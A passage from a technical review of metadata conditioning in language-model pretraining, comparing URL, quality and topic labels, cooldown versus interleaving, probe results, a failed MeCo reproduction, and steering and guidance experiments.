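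Overlap between the labels would explain why a second label adds nothing, but not why it removes the gain from the first. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest that the labels give conflicting signals, because the groups a model infers from addresses may differ from the predefined ones. The model may also get less practice at working things out from the text when the labels reveal more. In the grammar experiments, the most informative labels likewise helped least once they were removed.

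Testing with labels in the prompt could distinguish these explanations. If the labels conflict, a model trained on both should do badly even when the prompt includes them. If the problem is too little training without labels, the model should do badly only when they are absent.

Developers have combined labels at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash*, a model with 196 billion parameters, trained on documents that started with their content type, language, domain and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict these labels. Its developers then masked the loss on the labels, assuming the model could already use them. They do not report what each label contributes.

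### Which part of an address matters

Fan and colleagues split the full address into three parts and trained a model on each. The first part, "https://", is the same for nearly every page. The second is the domain name, which identifies the site. The third is the path, such as "/wiki/Metadata", which identifies the page. They call the path the suffix, but the suffixes in Gao and colleagues' experiment were domain endings such as "org".

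| Part of the address used as the label | Average over nine tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ("https://") | 46.6 | −0.1 |
| Path | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| Domain name | 47.2 | 0.5 |
| Full address | 47.7 | 1.0 |

The domain name provides about half of the gain. The path has little effect alone but adds to the gain when combined with the domain name. Fan and colleagues infer that the two parts carry complementary information. The domain name is a rough guide to format and quality, and the path often names the subject.

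Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found full addresses only 0.1 points better than domain names. On the eight benchmarks that both groups use, full addresses lead by 0.4 points in Gao and colleagues' runs and by 0.7 in Fan and colleagues'. The 0.4-point lead comes entirely from CommonsenseQA, where the model with full addresses scored 4.5 points higher. On the other seven tasks taken together, it did slightly worse than the model with domain names. The evidence for including the path therefore comes mainly from Fan and colleagues' experiments.

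The copying effect, in which words from the path make training loss fall faster, does not seem to matter for the benchmarks. Gao and colleagues' random strings contain no words to copy, yet they produced the full gain.

### Labels after the document

When a label comes first, the model reads it and then predicts the text. Fan and colleagues also tried putting it at the end, where it cannot help with the text at all. The label then becomes a small extra task, in which the model must predict the quality, topic or address of the document it has just read. They therefore kept the label in the training loss:

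$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{after}}(x, c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_\theta(m(c) \mid x)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on plain text, so the model needs no cooldown. The second term trains the model to infer the source from the text, a skill it doesn't practice when the label comes first.

| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
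| Quality, coarse | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Fine topics worked equally well in both positions. With fine topics or coarse quality scores at the end, the model reached the standard model's final score after 80 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. With the best labels at the front, it needed only 60 billion. Web addresses lost nearly all of their benefit when placed at the end, perhaps because they contain many arbitrary characters that a model could not predict however well it understood the text.

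These results suggest that metadata can help in more than one way. A label at the end gives the model no information while it reads the document, so it cannot reduce confusion between sources as a label at the front can. Its benefit presumably comes from training the model to keep track of what kind of document it is reading. However, a model with the address in front and the coarse quality score at the end did no better than one with the address alone.

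For quality scores at the end, the coarse version did better than the fine one, which reverses the pattern for labels at the front. Fan and colleagues checked that the model could predict the fine scores accurately, and suggest that it focused too much on this task and neglected others. But the reversal may not be real, because the difference in the averages comes from a single benchmark, Social IQA, where the model with fine scores got 36.5 and the one with coarse scores got 40.6. On the other eight tasks, both models average about 48.0.

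### Tokens without content and metadata in embeddings

Fan and colleagues also trained a model with a "label" that contains no information. They added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put the same five in front of 90% of the sequences. The model averaged 47.1, or 0.4 points more than the model with standard training.

Grouping doesn't easily explain this, because all the labelled documents had the same label. The five tokens can't collect information about the document either, because each token in this type of model can draw only on the tokens before it. Their activations are therefore the same every time, and work like a small set of extra parameters that later tokens can read from to varying degrees. Fan and colleagues describe testing this model with prompts that contained only the empty markers, so the benefit seems to last even without the five tokens.

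Fine-grained quality scores and fine-grained topics brought 0.6 points, only 0.2 more than tokens with no content, so part of their benefit may have nothing to do with quality or topic. Empty markers alone brought no gain, so adding extra tokens is probably not enough by itself. Differences of a few tenths of a point could also be chance, since the standard model was run only once.

All of these labels describe whole documents and appear as tokens in the text. *LIME* (Sztwiertnia, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) instead attached metadata to individual tokens. It added information about each token's syntax, meaning and context to the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. This increases the number of parameters by only 0.01% and takes up no space in the text. With this metadata, models with 500 million to 2 billion parameters adapted to the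 training data up to 56% faster.

That figure is not comparable with the 33% or 40% savings from web addresses, because it measures how quickly the model fits the training text with the metadata in its input, while the savings from addresses come from benchmarks without labels. Results for a variant in which each token carries metadata about the next token are not comparable either. Sztwiertnia and colleagues report that this variant improved reasoning by up to 38% and arithmetic by up to 35%, but the model had advance information about the next token of the answer.

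*Steerable by Design* (2026) also keeps the label outside the text, but its aim is reliable control over the output rather than faster training. Its labels are features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many components. These labels are far more detailed than a domain name and describe what the upcoming text should or should not contain. A separate encoder passes them to the language model, so text in the prompt cannot change them, though it can still influence the source a model infers for that text.

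### What attention and probes reveal

To investigate how labels change what models learn, Fan and colleagues first measured attention on 100 documents with full addresses in front. In attention, a model draws on earlier tokens by assigning them weights that add up to one. The opening "https://" received a large share of the weight, although it is the same for every page and training on it alone brought no gain. The domain name and path received relatively little.

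This pattern is a known side effect of attention, called an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to one even when nothing earlier is relevant, and models tend to put the surplus on the first few tokens. The amount of attention a part of the label receives is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

Fan and colleagues generated documents of high, medium and low quality and measured how strongly the first 100 tokens of each attended to each of the five contentless tokens in the last layer. The patterns differed more between quality levels than within them, but did not separate clearly by topic or format. High-quality documents gave noticeably less weight to the fourth token. The model had apparently learned to treat good and bad text differently without any quality labels, but the difference in attention does not show that this raised its scores.

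Fan and colleagues used probes on the labelled models. They gave each model plain text, took its activations at the 100th token (or the last one, in shorter documents), and trained a small three-layer network on these to predict a property of the document.

| Property | Documents | Choices | Training labels with the best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 15,000 web pages | 3 levels | Full address, fine quality score |
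| Topic | 20,000 web pages | 20 topics | Fine quality score in front; address or fine topic at the end |
| Author | 2,157 Guardian articles | 13 authors | Full address, fine topic |

On all three, the probes did worst with the standard model. Models trained with metadata seem to represent more clearly what kind of text they are given, even without a label. This fits one of Gao and colleagues' two hypotheses, that labels help a model organize the corpus.

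The grammar experiments seemed to show the opposite, but only after very short prompts. Fan and colleagues probed at the 100th token, by which point the subject of an ordinary web page is usually clear. Probes after five or ten words would better test whether labels also do harm on short web text.

Better decoding does not establish why the benchmark scores improve. In Fan and colleagues' results, coarse quality and topic labels also made topics easier to decode than in the standard model, but did not raise the benchmark average. Fine labels improved decoding only modestly more. If clearer representations of topic were enough to raise the scores, the coarse labels should have raised them too.

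The labelled models might also represent topic and quality more clearly because they are better trained, rather than being better because of those representations. To check their method, Fan and colleagues applied the same probes to Qwen2.5, a family of more capable models. Accuracy was higher for the Qwen model of similar size, and higher again for one with 7 billion parameters, so stronger models evidently represent topic and quality more clearly in general.

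A three-layer probe can also find patterns in a model's activations that play no part in its predictions. And it is unsurprising that a probe can predict quality from the activations of a model trained on quality scores. A stronger test would remove the information about topic or quality from the labelled model's activations and run the benchmarks again. If the labelled model then lost its lead over the standard model, and the standard model's scores fell little after the same removal, that would be evidence that the clearer representations produce the gain.

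## Experiments on removing the labels

Gao and colleagues tested whether a model needs any unlabelled text by training one with a domain name in front of every document for all 160 billion tokens. They compared it with three other models, including one trained by interleaving. All the tests used prompts with five solved examples and no label. The last column again leaves out OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA.

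| Training text | Average over ten tasks | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Average over the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled only | 55.7 | 64.8 | 42.7 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Labelled only | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.8 | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed throughout | 56.4 | 63.7 | 43.1 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| 90% labelled, then 10% unlabelled (MeCo) | 56.7 | 63.8 | 44.1 | 38.5 | 59.7 |

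Training only on labelled text costs 5.4 points, several times what labels add when some of the text is unlabelled.

### What goes wrong without unlabelled text

Two benchmarks account for about three quarters of the decline. The CommonsenseQA score falls by 27.6 points, and the ARC-Challenge score drops to 28.8, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Seven of the other eight scores fall by 1.4 to 5.2 points. TruthfulQA rises by 5.8 points, but this is weak evidence of quality, since the standard model also scored higher on it early in training than at the end.

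ARC-Easy has the same kind of questions as ARC-Challenge, yet it fell by only 2.7 points. A failure to learn science should have hurt both scores. The scoring may explain part of the difference. In the cloze format, OLMES corrects scores on some tasks, including ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, for answers that are common in any context. It divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after the single word "Answer:". That prompt has no label and gives almost no clue about the source, so a model trained only with labels should do worst there. A poor estimate would distort the score even if the model handled the question well. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't fit OpenBookQA, which has the same correction but fell by only 3.4 points.

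The theory in the earlier sections does not fully explain the damage either. It predicts trouble mainly on short prompts, but the model can infer a good deal about the source from five solved quiz questions. A more likely cause is that every training document began with "URL:", so the model never saw one that began any other way. It may have learned to use its knowledge only after that prefix.

Testing the same model with a label in the prompt would take little compute. If its scores recovered, the knowledge was already in the model, and a user could supply a label every time, as with CTRL.

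### How long the cooldown should be

The cooldown recovers the lost performance with very little training. Under the learning-rate schedule, the cooldown's share of the run, the last 10% of steps, accounts for only about 2% of the summed learning rate, which is a rough measure of how far training can move the parameters. Yet the model with a cooldown scores 6.4 points higher than the model without one. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to teach a model that much about science or everyday life. More plausibly, the cooldown lets the model use on plain text what it had already learned from labelled text.

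Gao and colleagues also tried cooldowns of 20% and 30%. The labelled-only and standard models serve as the 0% and 100% cooldowns. The last two columns come from the schedule's formula.

| Cooldown | Unlabelled tokens | Average over ten tasks | Learning rate when the labels stop | Share of summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 50.3 | | 0% |
| 10% | 16 billion | 56.7 | 12% of peak | 2% |
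| 20% | 32 billion | 56.8 | 19% of peak | 5% |
| 30% | 48 billion | 56.2 | 30% of peak | 9% |
| 100% | 160 billion | 55.7 | | 100% |

The difference between 10% and 20% is too small to mean anything. The drop at 30% is probably real, though about half of it comes from CommonsenseQA, where the score fell from 63.8 to 60.9. The average has to decline eventually, because a 100% cooldown would leave no labels to provide a benefit. The experiments tested nothing between 0% and 10%, where the average rises by more than six points, so a cooldown of 2% or 5% might be enough. In the earlier work with "good" and "bad" tags, Korbak and colleagues left only 1% of sentences untagged, although they scattered these through the whole run.

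The main run's intermediate results provide some further evidence. Every MeCo checkpoint had a cooldown of 16 billion tokens, which made up half of the training at 32 billion tokens and a tenth at 160 billion. At the four checkpoints where the cooldown was between 20% and 50% of training, MeCo led the standard model by 0.1 to 0.8 points. At the five where it was below 20%, the lead was between 1.0 and 1.5 points. This fits the idea that the benefit grows with the labelled share of training. But total training also grew, and labels might just take a while to help.

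The best length for the unlabelled period may also depend on the learning rate schedule. Gao and colleagues note that it could vary with model size, corpus and number of tokens, and that searching every combination would take too much compute. Under their cosine schedule, the learning rate is already low when the labels stop. Other schedules hold it constant until a final decay, as in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*. If such a run dropped its labels at the start of a linear decay over the last 20% of training, the unlabelled text would get about 11% of the summed learning rate, slightly more than in MeCo's 30% cooldown. A shorter period without labels might then be better, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. The experiments in *Training Dynamics* all start from the same model, trained up to the decay, and vary only what happens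 afterwards. Testing label removal in the same way would take fairly little compute, because each extra variant would need only the last part of a run.

### Cooldown or interleaving

Gao and colleagues conclude that a final cooldown gives better and more consistent gains than interleaving. Their evidence is a 0.3-point difference in average score across ten tasks, with one run of each method. The whole difference comes from ARC-Easy, where the MeCo model scored 75.7 and the interleaved model 72.5. On the other nine tasks together, the two models are level.

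Without OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the interleaved model scores slightly lower than the model from standard training and the MeCo model scores slightly higher, but both differences could be due to chance. In these runs, either method prevents the collapse, and the scores give little reason to prefer one.

The similarity is a little surprising, because the two methods use unlabelled text differently. With interleaving, unlabelled documents get 10% of the summed learning rate, since they appear at every stage. In the cooldown they get 2%, but no training follows to undo their effect, which apparently makes up for the smaller share.

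### The failed reproduction

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a direct but unsuccessful attempt to replicate MeCo, with web-address labels for 90% of training and plain text for the last 10%. The averages over nine tasks were as follows.

| Training | Five examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Labels, then cooldown | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Full addresses, interleaved | 47.8 | 46.9 |

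With five examples in the prompt, the MeCo model beat the standard model on five tasks and lost on four. Without examples it did half a point worse, mostly because of CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest that differences in the datasets, the models or the test software might be responsible.

| | Original MeCo experiment | Attempted reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 160 billion tokens of DCLM | 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu |
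| Model | 1.6 billion parameters, 24 layers | 1.5 billion parameters, 16 layers |
| Peak learning rate | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Weight decay | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Tokens per batch | About 4 million | About 2 million |
| Sequence length | 8,192 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Label format | "URL:", the domain name, a blank line | Web address between two marker tokens |
| Start of a test prompt | Plain text | Empty pair of markers |
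| Test software | OLMES, better of two formats | LM-Eval-Harness |
| Tasks not shared | OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA | LAMBADA |

The last row may matter most, because most of MeCo's original gain came from OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, and the reproduction used neither. The next table gives the gains over standard training on the eight tasks that both groups used, with five examples in the prompt. The figure for interleaved full addresses is the three-seed average from Fan and colleagues.

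| Method | DCLM runs | FineWeb-Edu runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, then cooldown | 0.2 with domain names, 0.6 with full addresses | −0.1 |
| Domain names, interleaved | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Full addresses, interleaved | Not tested | 1.1 |

On the same tasks, the gain was 0.2 points in the original and −0.1 in the reproduction. Two single runs can easily differ by that much, so the reproduction is weak evidence against the original result on these tasks. It also could not test the two benchmarks where MeCo helped most. But it does weaken the case for MeCo as a general improvement, because a recipe that works broadly should also have raised scores on a different set of tasks.

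The gap within the FineWeb-Edu experiments is harder to explain. The runs used the same corpus, model and software, yet the interleaved run with full addresses scored about a point higher than the run with a cooldown. Part of the gap could come from a difference in labels. If the cooldown run used domain names, as MeCo does, it should be compared with the interleaved run with domain names, which averaged 47.2 over the nine tasks. That comparison would halve the gap.

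The learning rate is another possible explanation. In both setups it falls to a tenth of its peak, so the original MeCo run ended at 0.0003, which was the reproduction's peak. The two cooldowns had a similar number of steps, roughly 4,000 and 5,000, but the steps in the reproduction were about ten times smaller and may have been too small to get the model used to plain text. However, Gao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points with a peak of only 0.0005, which counts against this explanation, although a single gain of that size is weak evidence.

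The marker tokens could also have hurt the MeCo model's test results. The interleaved models were trained throughout on data that included empty pairs of markers, like the one in the test prompt. If the cooldown documents were plain text without markers, the test prompt was the MeCo model's first input with an empty pair. Running the test without the markers would settle this and require no new training.

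A proper comparison would require training both methods with the same labels and setup, using several seeds for each, and scoring the models on all eleven tasks. Until someone does this, the evidence seems stronger for interleaved full addresses, which were tested with three seeds and improved scores across many tasks.

### The practical trade

With interleaving, every checkpoint works on plain text, a practical advantage that Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi point out. A developer can therefore follow ordinary benchmark scores during the run, stop early if the money runs out, or continue past the planned end.

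When a run ends with a cooldown, a checkpoint from the labelled stage is about as misleading as the labelled-only model in the first table. To learn how the run is going, the developer has to branch off and run a separate cooldown. Cooldowns for the nine checkpoints of the MeCo curve that had any labelled training used 144 billion tokens, of which the finished model needed only 16 billion. The other 128 billion increased the run's training tokens by 80%. A developer who checked progress twice would use far fewer extra tokens, and shorter test cooldowns might be good enough.

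A cooldown also requires the developer to decide in advance when training will end. A developer who later wants to train for longer with labels would naturally return to the last labelled checkpoint and discard the cooldown.

With a cooldown, however, the developer can choose the unlabelled text after most of the training is finished, and can try several choices from the same checkpoint. The developer can also combine the two approaches by including a small share of unlabelled documents throughout training and ending with a short unlabelled stage.

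### Labels in a production model

*Step 3.5 Flash* appears to be the only technical report from 2025 or 2026 on a large production model that describes labels of this kind. StepFun, the Chinese company that developed the model, wrote each label as a readable string giving the content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source.

StepFun's pretraining had two stages: 14.6 trillion tokens of broad text, then 3 trillion tokens with more code and more high-quality text. StepFun trained the model to predict the string for only about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, or 22% of the total. After that, it masked the loss on the string but kept showing it to the model, whereas MeCo removes the label.

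The report does not describe any later stage without the strings or include a comparison run without them, although it carefully compares other design choices, some on models with 100 billion parameters. The model's strong results therefore provide no evidence about whether labels help or whether a cooldown is necessary at this scale.

A model like this may not need a separate cooldown. After pretraining, the model was trained on another 750 billion tokens of code, tool use and long documents, then fine-tuned on 871,000 examples of questions, conversations and other tasks. If the fine-tuning examples had no labels, which seems likely for conversations, they would have accustomed the model to unlabelled prompts. People use the fine-tuned model, so its behavior without a label depends largely on this last stage. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with such fine-tuning, and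 their results apply to models that have only been pretrained.

### What default behavior the cooldown teaches

Without a label, a model has to estimate how likely each possible source is. A MeCo model learns these probabilities mostly from the cooldown, so the mixture of cooldown text should affect the model more than a tenth of the data normally would. This is a prediction from the theory that experiments have not yet tested directly.

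Let $\pi_c$ be the share of source $c$ in the unlabelled text. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_c\, p(x \mid c)$. If the developer changes the shares from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the odds between two sources $a$ and $b$ become

$$\frac{p'(a \mid x)}{p'(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi'_a / \pi'_b}{\pi_a / \pi_b} \cdot \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)}$$

The first factor is the same for every prompt. It matters a lot when the source is unclear from the prompt and very little otherwise.

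The theory section's invented example had 30% reference pages, which usually get a certain claim right, and 70% fiction, which usually does not. Suppose the developer doubles the share of reference pages in the cooldown.

| Reference share of the cooldown | True completion after an uninformative prompt | After the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the rest of training | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
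| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the cooldown contains only unlabelled reference pages, an ideal learner would treat every unlabelled prompt as the start of a reference page. It could retain what it learned from labelled fiction and use it when prompted with a label, but not by default. A real cooldown is short and has a low learning rate, so the shift would probably be smaller.

Gao and colleagues avoided any such shift by taking the cooldown text from the same corpus as the labelled text. Their model's default output should therefore be close to DCLM's usual mix of text, which includes encyclopedias, forums and fan fiction. The particular documents drawn for the cooldown should matter little, judging by the nearly equal scores of the standard run's three alternative endings.

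Deliberate selection has a larger effect. Li and colleagues took the released MeCo model, which had already been through its cooldown, and trained it on another 8 billion tokens of DCLM in three ways. They tested all the models without labels on ten benchmarks, some of which were not used in the MeCo experiments.

| Further training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 |
| Random documents, unlabelled | 51.6 |
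| Top half by a quality classifier, unlabelled | 52.4 |
| Random documents with new labels | 53.5 |

The model scored 0.7 points higher with the selected documents than with the random ones, and about half of the difference came from CommonsenseQA. The selected text may have moved the model's default towards more careful sources, or it may just have been better material to learn from. Li and colleagues did not give the same two sets of documents to a model trained without labels, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

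Four runs could distinguish a change in the model's default from better knowledge. Two would have labels for the first 90% of training and two would not. In each pair, one run would end on random text and the other on selected text. The selected text should raise the score in both pairs, but a larger gain after labelled training would suggest that the default had changed. Comparing short and long prompts would provide another check, since the formula suggests that a change in the default should show up mainly on short prompts, whereas better knowledge should help on long ones too.

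Developers routinely save their best text for the end of training, which makes the two effects even harder to tell apart in production runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* used only the higher-quality tiers of books and papers in its second stage. In StepFun's tests, balancing web text across clusters of similar documents late in training also improved scores on many benchmarks. If a developer removed labels at the same time as such a change in data, any improvement could come from the new data alone.

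Developers can also use a late stage to shape behavior deliberately. One variant in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) replaces the final decay of the learning rate with training on harmful documents that include added written reflections, and only the reflections count toward the loss. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, this stage lasted 14,585 steps, compared with about 5,000 for the decay it replaced, because each sequence held a single document. The stage adds annotations, whereas MeCo removes them, but both rely on the idea that the last part of training strongly influences the model's default behavior.

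### Whether labels can stay to the end

The labels may not need to be removed, judging by the last row of Li and colleagues' results. The model in that row trained on labels again after MeCo's cooldown, with no second cooldown, and still got the best average on prompts without labels. A small language model had labeled each document with a description such as "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen".

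The result is consistent with the collapse of the labelled-only model, because this model had already trained on 16 billion tokens of plain text. Another 8 billion tokens with labels were apparently too few for it to lose its ability to handle plain text. About half of the one-point gain over the starting model comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The score on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.1 points.

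Li and colleagues describe no cooldown for their smaller models trained from scratch either, yet these also did well without labels. This is harder to reconcile with the MeCo experiment. The models were trained on only about 8 billion tokens, which may have been too few for them to become dependent on labels. The labels also use a small set of ordinary words, which may be easier to do without than the name of a website. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

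### Steering after removal

After a 10% cooldown, the model keeps much of its response to labels. When Gao and colleagues put an invented web address suited to each benchmark in the prompt, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model gained only 0.1. Li and colleagues repeated this on the released model and also measured a gain of about half a point. The interleaved model in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* gained half a point from suitable addresses too, so interleaving unlabelled text seems to preserve the response about as well as a cooldown does.

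These steering results do not cover the 20% and 30% cooldowns. Steering may weaken only slowly as the cooldown gets longer, because training on unlabelled documents does not penalize the model for responding to labels. The response should fade only as a side effect of other changes to the parameters. A longer cooldown would cause more of these changes because it starts at a higher learning rate. The 20% cooldown scored no better than the 10% one on plain prompts, so a developer who wants to steer the model has little reason to go beyond 10%.

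### Letting the model supply the label

Another approach keeps the labels and has the model write them. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), the model first writes an annotation and then a response that depends on it, and the researchers evaluate only the response. In terms of the averaging formula, the model draws a source $c$ from $p(c \mid x)$ and then text from $p(y \mid x, c)$. Over many responses, this gives exactly the average over sources that a cooldown on the original mixture is meant to teach, although each response follows one source throughout.

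This requires a model that has learned to predict labels, so the loss on labels cannot be masked for the whole of training. A MeCo model would need further training to do it. Step 3.5 Flash learned to predict its strings, so it might be able to.

*Steerable by Design* uses a similar method with much more detailed labels, each covering roughly 256 tokens of text. As the model processes one stretch, an extra output layer estimates how likely each of 844 features is to appear in the next. When generating text, the model labels the highest-scoring features as present and the lowest-scoring as absent, then writes the next stretch to match. The number of features labeled is random, but the features are picked by rank rather than sampled according to their probabilities. The default output is therefore probably closer to the most typical continuation than to the average over all continuations, and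 rare kinds of text may appear less often than they did in training.

Both methods avoid the sudden change from labelled to plain text, but an error in the label carries over into everything that follows. The source is hard to infer from a short prompt, so the model may infer the wrong one.

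## Tests of steering by a chosen source

In conditional inference, the user chooses the label, so the model doesn't have to infer the source. Gao and colleagues tested conditional inference on the MeCo model after its cooldown.

A label could make a model write more like an encyclopedia without making its writing more accurate. Most steering tests measure some mixture of style and accuracy, so their results need to be sorted by how much they reflect each, as well as counted.

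### Invented addresses for each benchmark

Gao and colleagues made up a web address to suit each benchmark, such as www.socialskillsassessment.com for Social IQA and www.factcheckfun.com for TruthfulQA. They did not test alternative addresses, a step that could have tuned their choices to the test questions. Adding the address to a prompt with five solved examples raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. The table gives the change on each benchmark. Its combined row for three benchmarks is an approximation calculated from the ten-task averages.

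| Benchmark | Change in the standard model | Change in the MeCo model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, average | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| All ten | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The largest changes are nearly the same in the MeCo model and the standard one. Both get better at TruthfulQA when the prompt starts with a fact-checking address and worse at ARC-Easy when it starts with www.sciencestudyquiz.com. Most of MeCo's advantage comes from PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, where the address helps the MeCo model and slightly hurts the standard one.

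The MeCo model's gain of half a point is about 50 questions out of 10,000. If the address changed whether the model was right on 500 questions, chance would move the total by about 22 in either direction. The gain is therefore probably real, and Li and colleagues' retest supports it. The 0.4-point difference between the two models' gains is less certain.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a similar test on models trained by interleaving, using real addresses such as www.factmonster.com. Suitable addresses raised the five-shot average from 47.8 to 48.3, suitable topic labels from 46.7 to 47.5, and the label "Quality Score: 5" from 46.6 to 47.0. Nearly all of the gain from the quality label came from CommonsenseQA, which rose from 41.0 to 44.3. The standard model scored 45.1 on that task without a label, so the quality label only recovered most of the drop caused by training with quality labels.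 The topic label helped a little more, raising CommonsenseQA from 42.6 to 46.0 and six other tasks by smaller amounts.

### A trivia site against a message board

Gao and colleagues also compared two real addresses, www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. They used four benchmarks, this time without solved examples in the prompt. For comparison, the last row gives the MeCo model's scores with five examples and no label.

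| Start of the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| No label | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 | 54.0 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| Five examples, no label | 75.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 51.2 | 58.7 |

On all four benchmarks, the unlabelled score lies between the scores for the two addresses, as expected if the default is a blend of sources. On CommonsenseQA, the trivia site's address raised the score by 6.2 points and the message board's lowered it by only 1.1, a gap of 7.3 points between them.

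The trivia address produced almost three quarters of the improvement that five solved examples did. On ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, it did slightly better than the examples. This helps explain why the invented addresses added only half a point in the earlier test, where the examples had already produced most of the improvement.

An address contains no facts about science or everyday life, so any gain has to come from better use of what the model has already learned. Part of the gain may come from the form of the answer. On a trivia site, a short correct answer usually follows a question, whereas on a message board the next line might be a joke or an insult. A model that has learned the answer could therefore still give it a lower probability after the message board's address. Gao and colleagues did not report the standard model's scores with these two addresses, so the size of the effect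 can't be attributed to training with labels.

### The toxicity test

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a label reduces harmful text. They had each model write 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens, once from an empty prompt and once after the label en.wikipedia.org. Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million human-rated comments, scored every sample for overall toxicity and for specific kinds such as obscenity and insults.

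The Wikipedia label lowered the average toxicity of both models. The reduction was larger in the MeCo model, whose labelled output was several times less toxic than the standard model's unlabelled output. That comparison combines the effects of the label and the training. Since the label also lowered the standard model's toxicity, part of the improvement does not require MeCo training.

A label should matter most when the prompt is empty, because the model has no other evidence about the source. If a model reproduced the mixture of documents in DCLM, only about ten of its 4,096 unlabelled samples would be Wikipedia articles, and the rest would include forum posts, fan fiction and comment threads. With the Wikipedia label, nearly all the samples should read like encyclopedia articles.

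This is mainly a change of genre. Encyclopedias contain few insults, so a model that writes encyclopedia entries will also produce few. That is little help to someone who needs a polite reply to an angry customer, because an encyclopedia entry wouldn't answer the customer. The test also leaves out hostile prompts. If the prompt contains abuse, the label steers the model toward whatever Wikipedia would print next, which might be an article that quotes more of it.

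### Amplifying the label

Guidance strengthens the effect of a label beyond what the model would do by itself. The method comes from image generation, where it is called classifier-free guidance. The model processes the prompt twice, with and without the label, and each time computes a logit for every possible next token, the raw score that it then converts into a probability. If $z_c$ are the logits with the label and $z_\varnothing$ those without, guidance uses

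$$z = z_\varnothing + g\,(z_c - z_\varnothing)$$

At $g = 0$ the label has no effect, and at $g = 1$ the result is the ordinary labelled prediction. Above 1, guidance exaggerates the difference that the label makes. A negative $g$ steers away from the label. In terms of probabilities,

$$p_g(y) \propto p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{g}$$

For an ideal predictor, Bayes' rule gives the ratio in brackets another meaning:

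$$\frac{p(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

It is the factor by which the token $y$ would raise the probability that the text comes from source $c$. A large $g$ therefore favors tokens distinctive of the source, even if they are rare there.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The prompt is "Caesar was killed because of his", and the only possible continuations are "power" and "jewelry". The model gives "jewelry" a probability of 1% without a label and 6% with a label for fashion blogs. The logit of "jewelry" minus that of "power" is $\ln(0.01/0.99) = -4.60$ without the label and $\ln(0.06/0.94) = -2.75$ with it, so the label adds 1.84. Guidance multiplies this effect by $g$, so the difference becomes $-4.60 + 1.84\,g$.

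| $g$ | Probability of "jewelry" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 94% |

Even with the fashion label, the model gives "power" a much higher probability than "jewelry". But the label raises the odds of "jewelry" about sixfold, and guidance at $g = 4$ multiplies the odds by that factor four times.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a similar result. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi asked a model trained with topic labels to complete a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated, using the label for a personal blog on fashion and beauty. At $g = 0$, the reason given was that he was trying to become king. At $g = 1$, it was that his killers feared for their own power, and the text turned to Roman clothing only afterwards. At $g = 2$, the reason was "his taste in makeup", and at $g = 4$, it was that "he wore too much jewelry".

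### What a model judge preferred

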